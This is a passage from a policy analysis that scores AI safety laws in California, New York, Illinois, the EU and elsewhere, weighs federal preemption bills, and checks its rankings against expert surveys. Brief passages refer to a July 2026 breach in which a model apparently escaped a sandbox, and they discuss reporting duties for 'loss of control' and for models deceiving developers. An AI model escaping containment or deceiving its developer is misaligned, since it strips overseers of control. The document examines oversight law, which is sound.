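| Child-safety assessments and audits (SB 1119) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 (0–0.45) | 0 |
| Removal of intimate deepfakes (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bans on intimate-image and child-abuse systems, EU | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 (0–0.45) | 0 |
| Labels and provenance marks, EU | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 (0–0.34) | 0 |
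| Automated decisions about individuals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| High-risk systems in critical infrastructure, EU | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.34 (0–0.69) | 0 |
| Training-data summaries, EU | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 (0–0.31) | 0 |
| No defence of AI autonomy (AB 316) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 (0–0.45) | 0 |
| Ban on AI intended to incite harm, Texas | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 (0–0.74) | 0.26 |
| Infrastructure risk policy, Montana | 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
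| Policy on nuclear weapons, US federal | 2 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The high scores for SB 1119, the EU bans, the labels and the training-data summaries use a pathway grade of 1, which assumes the indirect argument is correct. The central scores use a grade of 0 because the documents and marks that these duties produce, unlike activity logs, would rarely help in a catastrophe.

AB 316 gets 0 for demand because it changes what a company may argue in court but does not require it to do anything. Its high score raises demand to 3 by counting the ordinary duty of reasonable care, which the law helps to enforce. The high score is more appropriate for readers who think lawsuits seriously restrain frontier developers.

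The Texas ban scores 1 for checkability because only insiders are likely to know what a developer intended. Its low overall score assumes that nobody who wants to incite mass violence would obey it. Its high score treats the ban as direct, raises checkability to 2 because the attorney general can demand information, and counts the fines as ordinary fixed ones. The EU infrastructure clause has a wide range for similar reasons. It scores 0 if frontier developers leave infrastructure systems to other suppliers, and 0.69 if they build them and human oversight would stop a failure as it happened.

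## Could federal law or the courts displace the state rules?

Preemption is the principle that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing that states may not regulate a subject, or by implication, when a court finds that the state and federal rules are incompatible or that Congress intended only federal law to govern the subject.

Congress has not yet passed a statute that displaces SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, but it could. A court could also strike down the state laws as unconstitutional. The scores for the state clauses assume that neither happens.

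### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct such a standard, and a Justice Department litigation task force may target them. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the order threatened states with lawsuits and funding cuts for protecting their residents (*Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*, 2025).

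The order can't repeal a state law, because a president generally needs authority from Congress to override one. It can make a state law expensive to keep, but that did not deter the three states. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order and remains in force, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July.

The order also led to a legislative framework, which the White House published on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress to enact by the end of the year, as Proskauer reports. The framework would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but keep some state authority, according to Biometric Update. The following week Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, led a group of senators in introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December order (Sen. Schatz's office (2026)). Repealing the order would not change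 any score, because the order displaced no state law.

### The constitutional objections

Davis Wright Tremaine expected the federal government to make two main arguments against the RAISE Act, and both would apply almost equally to the California and Illinois laws.

One argument is that the duties to write and publish a safety framework are "compelled speech", which the First Amendment restricts. States can usually reply that, since *Zauderer* in 1985, the Supreme Court has let them require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. That description fits a model's release date and test results fairly well, but it fits a company's opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe less well. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made social media platforms report how they handled content such as hate speech,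 partly because the reports would have required opinions on contested subjects. A frontier developer could rely on that decision. California could answer that SB 53 lets a company describe its own safety practices in its own words, and that the leading developers were publishing such documents before any law required it.

The First Amendment objection is strongest against the framework and the transparency report, which are public. It is weaker against confidential incident reports, and weaker still against the ban on false statements, because the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims.

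The other argument relies on the "dormant" commerce clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's power over trade between states. It prevents a state from discriminating against out-of-state businesses or burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. A developer has one set of safety practices for each model, so New York's rules may in effect decide how a Californian company manages its models everywhere.

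The states have a good reply to the argument that their laws unduly burden interstate commerce. The laws treat local and outside companies alike, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the farms it affected were in other states. The justices disagreed about how far courts may weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, so challengers can still make this argument. But the three frontier laws are so similar that a company can satisfy most of their requirements with one framework, which makes it hard to argue that complying with all three is an excessive burden.

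### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce laws of general application and laws on how people use or offer AI systems after release.

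Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document also said the draft would preempt California's law on training-data summaries (AB 2013) and part of the state's law on watermarks.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2026) expects the clause to reach further. The draft's definition of development includes training, fine-tuning and the tests used to decide whether a model is ready for release. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in 2012 when it held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. A chatbot law that a company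 could obey only by retraining its model might therefore be preempted too. Bullock considers it almost certain that the clause would preempt the Texas act and the law that replaced Colorado's 2024 AI act.

In return, the draft would create federal versions of most of the state duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, large developers would publish safety frameworks and be audited by a licensed auditor every six months. The auditor would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, which an Illinois auditor does not do. Developers would report stolen weights and loss of control within 15 days, even if no one had been hurt. The draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer, the only kind that the state laws make reportable before harm occurs.

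The draft's whistleblower clause is weaker than California's. It protects employees who report a breach of federal law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft's safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and introduced it with four other members on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

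The new bill preempts fewer kinds of law. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It preserves state laws that protect minors, regulate people who use or deploy AI, or apply to businesses generally. But it replaces the three-year bar with one that has no expiry date.

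Section 9 forbids states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas. California could argue that the duties it enacted in 2025 are not new. That argument would be hard to win, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, and a ban on enforcing laws would have little effect if it exempted existing ones.

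The wording also leaves a gap that may be unintended. A state could arguably ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk, because such a ban, like the one New York deleted in March, is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting. A developer would reply that the ban conflicts with the federal system and that Congress preempted it by implication.

The federal duties would depend on a company's size:

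| Developer | Threshold | Main federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | The duties above, plus a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and a yearly audit of compliance |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The duties above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

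These thresholds would cover some companies that the state laws do not. A start-up with $60 million in sales and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years would need a framework under the federal bill but not under SB 53. But a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent only $700 million on AI in three years would need one under SB 53 and not under the bill. A laboratory with no revenue, funded entirely by investors, would not need one under either.

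Assessors of the very large developers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an outside standard, which no state law has, but it is unusual for public safety because a model promising enormous economic gains could pass with a risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful model.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on new evidence. Violating an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. The government could not use any other federal power to restrict a model on those grounds, so officials could not again use export controls, as they did in June, if their reason was imminent catastrophic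 risk.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach in July, if one of the models involved was above the compute threshold. The definition includes any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is injured, and it keeps the deception clause that the June draft dropped.

The bill's plan for replacing state rules has two weaknesses. Section 9 has no delayed start, but companies would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, so the state duties could lapse up to a year before the federal framework duty began. The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If dangerous models came to need less than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the federal duties to them, and states could not require disclosure, audits or incident reports in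 the meantime.

### The Senate and the new Congress

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would override state AI laws. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed over who should run the safety tests, so it was not clear which state duties the bill would displace.

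Cantwell has taken a separate approach. In March she said she was "committed to developing a federal standard that works", according to a news briefing on Rep. Lieu's website. The briefing describes her as the lead Democratic negotiator during two Republican attempts at preemption in 2025. By early October she had put forward a framework for frontier AI, which Londono (2026) reviewed in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The framework will not displace any state law unless Congress enacts a bill that does so.

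Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft in March that would preempt state laws conflicting with its provisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The state frontier laws might survive if a company could obey both sets of rules.

Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both houses in November, which puts Cantwell in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. She would then have more say over whether, and how far, a bill preempts state law. President Trump could still veto a bill that left the state laws alone.

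### When a state accepts a federal rule

The three state laws already allow developers to meet state duties by following designated federal rules instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency first designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal rule. Once it has done so, breaking that rule violates state law.

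California and New York accept federal substitutes only for incident reports, so complying with a federal rule, however strict, would not release a company from those states' duty to publish and follow a framework. Illinois also accepts federal substitutes for its framework and audit duties, if the substitutes include independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would appear to meet that condition for large developers, but the voluntary testing programme under the June 2026 order would not.

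Morrison Foerster suggests that these clauses make implied preemption less likely, because a court has less reason to find a conflict when a state accepts equivalent federal rules. The clauses do not protect state rules from express preemption. If Congress barred states from enforcing incident-reporting duties, California could not preserve its own duty by declaring the federal one equivalent, although the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to enforcing the federal duties.

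### One rule or many

Supporters of a single national rule mostly argue that differing state laws are costly. Rep. Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and Londono calls such patchworks costly and confusing. The current patchwork is a light burden on frontier developers, because the three laws are nearly identical and apply to a small number of very rich companies.

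Bullock makes a better argument, that a federal department could have more capacity to regulate. Illinois defines audit quality only in a few vague phrases, and its auditors compete for business from the companies they audit. A federal department with power to write rules could license auditors and set minimum standards. It could also require more from a company such as xAI, which according to Bullock complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general framework.

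Bullock argues that in Illinois only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit discourages companies from hiring lenient auditors. The FRONTIER Act would weaken that safeguard by making licensed verification organizations immune from nearly all suits over a catastrophe, which would leave the possible loss of a licence as the main deterrent.

Opponents fear that Congress would replace state rules with weaker federal ones that states can't strengthen. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Some on the right also object. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a Texas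 Republican, calling preemption a "non-starter". An opinion article in Fortune (2026) warns that the dispute over preemption could block a federal law that the country needs regardless.

Bullock's position is between these camps. He thought the June draft was the best federal framework yet proposed but would still do more harm than good, because it would also block whatever states might pass from 2027 through 2029. He called it "a very reasonable compromise" to replace state rules on transparency, auditing and reporting with federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act is close to that compromise, but its preemption has no end date. States have so far acted much faster than Congress, so a permanent bar is a serious drawback, and restoring the three-year limit would remove much of the objection.

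### Which scored clauses would disappear

| State clause | Score as written | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks (California, New York, Illinois) | 0.56, 0.56, 0.74 | Goes | Duty to publish goes; duty to follow is arguable |
| Transparency reports and internal-use summaries | 0.28 and 0.24 | Goes | Goes |
| Bans on false statements about risk | 0.31 | Probably goes | Probably goes |
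| Incident reports | 0.24 | Probably goes | Goes |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | 0.37 | Goes | Goes |
| Whistleblower protection (California, Illinois) | 0.26 | Disputed | Stays |
| Ban on AI intended to incite harm (Texas) | 0.26 | Goes for development, may stay for deployment | Stays |

It is disputed whether the June draft would displace the whistleblower clauses. Trahan's office wanted federal standards to replace them, but the text bars only state laws on developing models, and a ban on dismissing whistleblowers is not obviously such a law. The clauses should survive the FRONTIER Act, since Section 9 covers what a developer discloses, not what its staff report. The Senate negotiators' bill could displace any provision in the table, depending on its text.

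The same method can be used to grade the FRONTIER Act's replacements for the state clauses. A framework duty with yearly audits would score 0.74, the same as Illinois's, or 0.82 if the federal minimum requirements were strict enough to count as an outside standard. Incident reports would score 0.47, about twice the states' 0.24. The emergency power would score between 0.82 and 0.90, depending on how well officials could check that a company had stopped using a model internally. Fines of up to $1 million a day could reach $365 million for a breach that lasted a year, or 0.73% of revenue for a company with $50 billion, although the Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the similar fines in the June draft might be less stringent than the states'.

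On paper, the bill is stronger than the state clauses it would displace. But its framework duty would score 0 for "today" on the day it passed, and if California's duty lapsed at once, large developers could go up to a year with no American law requiring them to have a safety plan. The EU's duties would still bind those that sell in Europe.

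## Do the scores agree with what experts say?

No panel of experts has graded these clauses. The closest substitute is published opinion, including surveys of specialists on which safety measures work and commentary on the laws by lawyers and think tanks. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is one real event to compare the scores against.

### The ranking

The table ranks the clauses that score above 0 and lists each clause's grades in the order pathway, coverage, demand, checkability and sanction. For the EU's power to withdraw a model, the last four grades multiply to 54, the fourth root of 54 is 2.71, and 2.71 ÷ 3 = 0.90. For California's whistleblower clause, the product is 6, its fourth root is 1.57, and 1.57 ÷ 3 = 0.52, which is halved to 0.26 because the pathway is indirect.

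| Rank | Clause | Grades | As written | Low–high | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require change or withdrawal, EU | 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 0.90 | 0.41–1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Assess, mitigate and secure, EU | 2, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.82 | 0.74–1.00 | 0.82 |
| 3 | Framework, Illinois | 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 0.74 | 0.28–0.82 | 0 |
| 4 | Test a model, EU | 2, 2, 1, 3, 3 | 0.69 | 0.31–0.76 | 0.69 |
| 5 | Serious-incident reports, EU | 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0.62 | 0.26–0.76 | 0.62 |
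| 6= | Framework, California | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0.56 | 0.24–0.74 | 0.56 |
| 6= | Framework, New York | 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 | 0.56 | 0.24–0.67 | 0 |
| 6= | Safety duty for the largest models, South Korea | 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.56 | 0.24–0.74 | 0 |
| 9 | Security assessment and filing, China | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0.38 | 0–0.45 | 0.38 |
| 10 | Yearly audit, Illinois | 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 0.37 | 0.28–0.82 | 0 |
| 11 | High-risk systems in infrastructure, EU | 1, 1, 3, 2, 3 | 0.34 | 0–0.69 | 0 |
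| 12= | False-statement ban, California | 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 | 0.31 | 0.26–0.41 | 0.31 |
| 12= | Demand information, EU | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0.31 | 0.26–0.69 | 0.31 |
| 14 | Transparency report, California | 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.31 | 0.28 |
| 15= | Whistleblowers, California | 1, 2, 3, 1, 1 | 0.26 | 0.22–0.82 | 0.26 |
| 15= | Whistleblowers, Illinois | 1, 2, 3, 1, 1 | 0.26 | 0–0.69 | 0 |
| 15= | Ban on AI intended to incite harm, Texas | 1, 2, 3, 1, 1 | 0.26 | 0–0.74 | 0.26 |
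| 18= | Internal-use summary, California | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.24 | 0.20–0.31 | 0.24 |
| 18= | Incident reports, California | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.24 | 0.20–0.62 | 0.24 |
| 18= | Incident reports, New York | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.24 | 0.20–0.56 | 0 |
| 18= | Incident reports, Illinois | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.24 | 0.20–0.69 | 0 |
| 18= | High-impact systems, South Korea | 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 | 0.24 | 0–0.47 | 0 |
| 23 | Whistleblowers, EU | 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 | 0.22 | 0.22–0.74 | 0.22 |
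| 24 | High-risk systems and incidents, Vietnam | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 0–0.28 | 0.17 |

New York's and Illinois's transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false-statement bans don't have separate rows because they start with the same central grades as California's. American export controls are left out because they are not an AI law.

Another 17 clauses score 0. Eight have no way of reducing catastrophic risk: California's two chatbot laws, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the EU's bans on intimate-image systems, the EU's and China's labelling rules, laws on automated decisions, and the EU's rule on training-data summaries. The other nine either bind no frontier developer or require nothing: California's two laws on auditors, Governor Newsom's September order, California's AB 316, the federal voluntary framework, Montana's infrastructure rule, the congressional policy on nuclear weapons, Japan's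 act, and the AI clause in China's Cybersecurity Law. Five of the 17 have high readings above 0, but none above 0.45.

The EU has four of the five highest scores, and the other is for an Illinois duty that does not start until 2028. Only 15 clauses score above 0 today, and of the American ones, only California's framework duty scores above 0.31.

### How wide are the ranges?

On average, a clause's high reading exceeds its low reading by 0.45, nearly half the scale. The gap ranges from 0.11 for California's transparency report to 0.74 for the Texas ban.

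The pathway grade causes most of the gap between a clause's lowest and highest scores. Reasonable readers could dispute this grade for 19 of the 24 clauses, and changing it from indirect to direct doubles a score. California's framework duty, for example, ranges from 0.24 to 0.74. If everyone agreed that its pathway was direct and disputed only the other grades, the range would be 0.47 to 0.74. Agreeing on the pathway in this way for every clause cuts the average gap from 0.45 to about 0.19. Agreeing on coverage instead cuts it only to about 0.35.

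Positions in the middle of the table therefore mean little. China's filing rule is ninth and the Illinois audit tenth, but using the audit's high reading and the filing rule's low reading would put the audit far ahead. The EU's duty to assess, mitigate and secure has a more reliable position, because its low reading of 0.74 equals or exceeds the high readings of 17 of the other 23 clauses.

The doubt about the pathway for safety frameworks reflects a gap in the evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, AI companies seldom set numerical limits on risk, and outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their frameworks. The review also cites a study that found companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

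### Would other people give the same grades?

The low and high readings are only guesses about where other readers would disagree. To measure disagreement, several people would have to grade the same clauses without seeing one another's answers.

Researchers often summarise the result with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how much the graders disagreed with how much they would have disagreed if somebody had shuffled all their grades at random:

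alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the graders agreed no more than chance would predict. Suppose two people each label ten clauses as direct or indirect and agree on eight. If they used the two labels equally often, chance would produce disagreement on about 53% of the clauses, so alpha is 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.53), or 0.62. Now suppose they labeled all eight of those clauses indirect, so they never agreed that a clause was direct. Because they rarely used "direct", chance would produce disagreement on only 19% of the clauses. They disagreed on 20%, so alpha is slightly below 0.

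By convention, an alpha above 0.6 indicates moderate reliability, according to *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026). Experts often fall short of that level when judging what AI can do. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated how far agents could automate work tasks and how much human involvement the tasks would need, with alphas of 0.54 and 0.51. The pathway grade asks for a similar kind of judgment, so an alpha near 0.5 would not be surprising.

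Clear written definitions should help graders agree. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) reports a test in which three people judged whether 75 examples complied with legal rules, including the AI Act's transparency article. After the first round, 38 of the 75 were in dispute. The graders then received written conditions for when each rule applied and judged 35 of the disputed examples again. In the end, all three rejected the label drafted by a language model for only five of the 75 examples. Many of the first-round disputes were about whether a rule applied. In 12 of the 18 cases where the graders' most common answer differed from the model's, a person thought the rule did not apply, while the model had labeled it as broken. A second team grading the AI laws might likewise disagree more about coverage than about how strict a clause is.

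A well-known index of shareholder rights shows the risk of relying on one team's reading of the law. In 1998 Rafael La Porta and three other economists counted how many of six legal rights shareholders had against company directors in each of 49 countries. More than a hundred articles later used the index. The legal scholar Holger Spamann rechecked the laws of 46 of the countries in *The "Antidirector Rights Index" Revisited* (2010) and corrected the scores of 33. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53, and two of the index's best-known findings no longer held. With the corrected scores, common-law countries did not protect shareholders significantly better than others, and the index did not predict how well stock markets developed.

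The shareholder index mainly recorded whether a right existed, which should be easier to determine than how a duty might prevent a disaster. Similar mistakes already appear in summaries of the AI laws, some of which rely on superseded drafts. A coder using the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have credited the state with a ban on unreasonably risky releases, worth about 0.69, that is not in the final act.

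### Two surveys of safety measures

Two surveys asked specialists to rate measures that resemble the clauses. Both were finished before any of the three state laws passed.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 51 of 92 invited experts rated 50 statements about what the leading AI companies should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About half of the respondents worked at those companies. Respondents agreed with nearly every statement, and the average rating was 1.39. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey completed by 76 of 303 invited experts, about 80% of them from universities or non-profits and 8% from industry. They said whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: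 disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and discrimination.

The surveys are not independent, because they share an author and the 2024 list of measures draws heavily on the 2023 one. No newer survey of comparable measures was available. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts, which covered the size of the risks and who should deal with them but not which measures would work.

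The next table pairs clauses with the closest measures in each survey. Where several laws contain a similar duty, the table generally uses the strongest version. For each measure, Uuk and colleagues give the lowest and highest share of experts who agreed across the four kinds of risk, so the comparison uses the midpoint.

| Clause | Score | Closest measure, Uuk and colleagues | Closest practice, Schuett and colleagues |
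|---|---|---|---|
| Require change or withdrawal, EU | 0.90 | Outside limits on risk that trigger a halt, 51–78% | Pause if a model has dangerous capabilities, 1.6 |
| Assess, mitigate and secure, EU | 0.82 | Risk assessment before release, 70–86% | Risk assessment before release, 1.9 |
| Test a model, EU | 0.69 | Outside audits of models before release, 62–87% | Outside audits of models, 1.8 |
| Serious-incident reports, EU | 0.62 | Incident reports and security information, 70–91% | Incident reports, 1.7 |
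| Yearly audit, Illinois | 0.37 | Outside assessment of testing procedures, 63–83% | Outside audits of governance, 1.3 |
| Transparency report, California | 0.28 | – | Publish views on risk, 1.4 |
| Whistleblowers, California | 0.26 | Whistleblower protection, 66–75% | – |
| Internal-use summary, California | 0.24 | – | Treat internal use like release, 1.0 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

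correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Seven clauses have a match in the 2023 survey. Their ranks by score and by survey differ by 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 places, in the order of the table. The squared differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − 84 ÷ 336, or 0.75. Two random rankings of seven items would agree at least this well about 3% of the time.

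Six clauses have a match in the 2024 survey, and their ranks differ by 5, 0, 0, 3, 1 and 1 places. The squares add up to 36, so the correlation is 1 − 216 ÷ 210, or −0.03, which means the rankings are unrelated. Most of the difference comes from the EU's power to withdraw a model, which has the highest score, while its match in the survey, limits that trigger a halt, came last. Without that pair, the correlation rises to 0.70. The two are a poor match, because the survey measure has a company prepare to stop at a limit set by somebody else, while the EU clause lets a regulator order a withdrawal. The experts also had to rate the limits as a measure against discrimination, for which a red line would be hard to draw.

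Someone who matched the clauses without knowing the scores might choose different pairs and get a different result. Together, the surveys give modest support for the order of most of the clauses but none for which clause ranks first.

The largest remaining disagreement concerns incident reporting, the measure that the 2024 respondents favoured most. If California's clause, which scores 0.24, replaces the EU's, the correlation with the 2023 survey falls from 0.75 to 0.50, and the correlation with the 2024 survey falls from −0.03 to −0.43. Uuk and colleagues asked about reports that cover near misses as well as actual harm, and several respondents said near misses were important to include, but California's law requires almost no reports of them. The experts could therefore be right to favour a good reporting system even if California's clause deserves its low score for defining incidents badly.

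Respondents to the 2024 survey were told to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and supervised by a competent regulator, which is equivalent to setting checkability and sanction to 3 for every clause in the formula. Recalculating the scores that way raises the correlation only from −0.03 to 0.09, so the instruction does not explain the mismatch. Some respondents objected that a measure's effect depended on those assumptions. They also thought measures relying only on a company's internal processes were less effective without independent oversight, which supports grading checkability separately.

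Almost two-thirds of the 2024 respondents included outside audits of models before release among their ten preferred measures, more than chose any other measure. None of the three state laws requires such an audit. Notifying a government before release was among the least popular practices in the 2023 survey, with an average score of 0.9. Academics averaged 1.5 and company staff 0.5, but the samples were too small for that difference to be statistically significant.

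### What the breach says about the scores

We cannot use the breach to confirm the current scores of the states' incident clauses, because it caused those scores to fall from 0.47 to 0.24. A fairer test uses the scores as they would have stood at the start of July 2026, when California's was the only American frontier law in force.

California's framework duty scored 0.56 and its incident clause 0.47, the two highest scores for any American clause at the time. The framework duty did not prevent the escape, but a duty with a middling score should be expected to fail sometimes. The incident clause failed more clearly, because the state concluded that it did not apply.

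Other clauses graded as direct may be just as overrated, since most are also untested. If a similar event showed that California's framework duty helped only indirectly, the duty's score would fall from 0.56 to 0.28.

The method made no prediction for the EU, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone and every clause on general-purpose models counted as 0 for "today". Other incidents have since given some reason to doubt the score of 0.62 for the EU's incident-reporting rule as written. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by LawAI, says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a registry of software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests this may be partly because it is unclear what the Act requires companies to report. If so, the pathway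 is probably indirect, and the score should be about 0.31. If OpenAI stayed silent because no fines were possible, 0.62 may still be right. Now that the Commission can impose fines, the next serious incident should provide better evidence.

Nothing in the breach tested the power to withdraw a model or the Illinois audit, since neither was available in July.

### Adding the grades instead of multiplying them

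If the method simply added the five grades, the highest possible total would be 14. Some clauses would move a long way:

| Clause | Score by the formula | Sum of grades |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, Illinois | 0.74 | 11 |
| Test a model, EU | 0.69 | 11 |
| Security assessment and filing, China | 0.38 | 11 |
| Child-safety assessments and audits, California | 0 | 11 |
| Bans on intimate-image and child-abuse systems, EU | 0 | 11 |
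| Framework, California | 0.56 | 9 |
| Removal of intimate deepfakes, US federal | 0 | 9 |
| Labels and provenance marks, EU | 0 | 9 |
| No defence of AI autonomy, California (AB 316) | 0 | 9 |
| Incident reports, California | 0.24 | 7 |

When the grades are added, California's child-safety law for chatbots ties for third place with the EU's power to test a model and ranks above the state's framework duty for frontier developers. China's filing rule rises from ninth to joint third. The California and China rules rank this high because they are strict and enforceable, and the pathway grade, which measures whether a rule affects catastrophic risk, makes up only two of the 14 points.

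The two methods rank the 24 clauses with a score above 0 in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95. They disagree mainly about clauses with no pathway. A compromise version keeps the pathway as a multiplier and adds only the other four grades. In that version, no clause in the main table overtakes another, though a few tie. Multiplying by the pathway therefore matters a great deal, but using a geometric mean for the other grades matters little for the clauses in that table.

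AB 316 is an exception, because its 0 for demand cancels its other grades. Adding the last four grades would raise it from 0 to 0.33, the same score that California's ban on false statements gets under that method. The rule that one zero cancels everything is probably too harsh for clauses like this, which work by changing who pays for harm.

### Disagreements about what the laws mean

Commentators who disagree about these laws are often arguing about different things. Some disagree about what a clause says, others about what it will cause, and others about how likely a catastrophe is.

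*Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of state bills, foreign rules and voluntary company policies, finds an emerging consensus on the broad content of the laws. But it warns that governments still disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often blocked legislation.

The definition of a reportable incident is the clearest example. News reports treated the July breach as plainly outside California's law, but Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable. The clause's score would return to 0.47 if a court held that breaking out of a sandbox counted as deceiving the developer and that the breach had materially increased catastrophic risk.

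Scoring a provision under different interpretations shows whether the choice between them matters, though not which one is correct. The dispute over the EU's definition of a serious incident changes the score by about 0.3. Some summaries of SB 53 wrongly give the maximum fine as $10 million, but using that figure would not change any score, because a fixed fine of that size earns the same sanction grade as the correct amount.

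### Disagreements about what the laws will do

In *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and credits it with holding developers to their safety commitments. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, lists New York's RAISE Act among the ten worst state AI policies and complains of "mountains of paperwork". Bailey and R Street describe much the same duties but predict different effects. Under the scoring method, Bailey's view fits a direct pathway for the framework clause and a score of 0.56, while R Street's fits an indirect pathway at best and a score of 0.28 or less.

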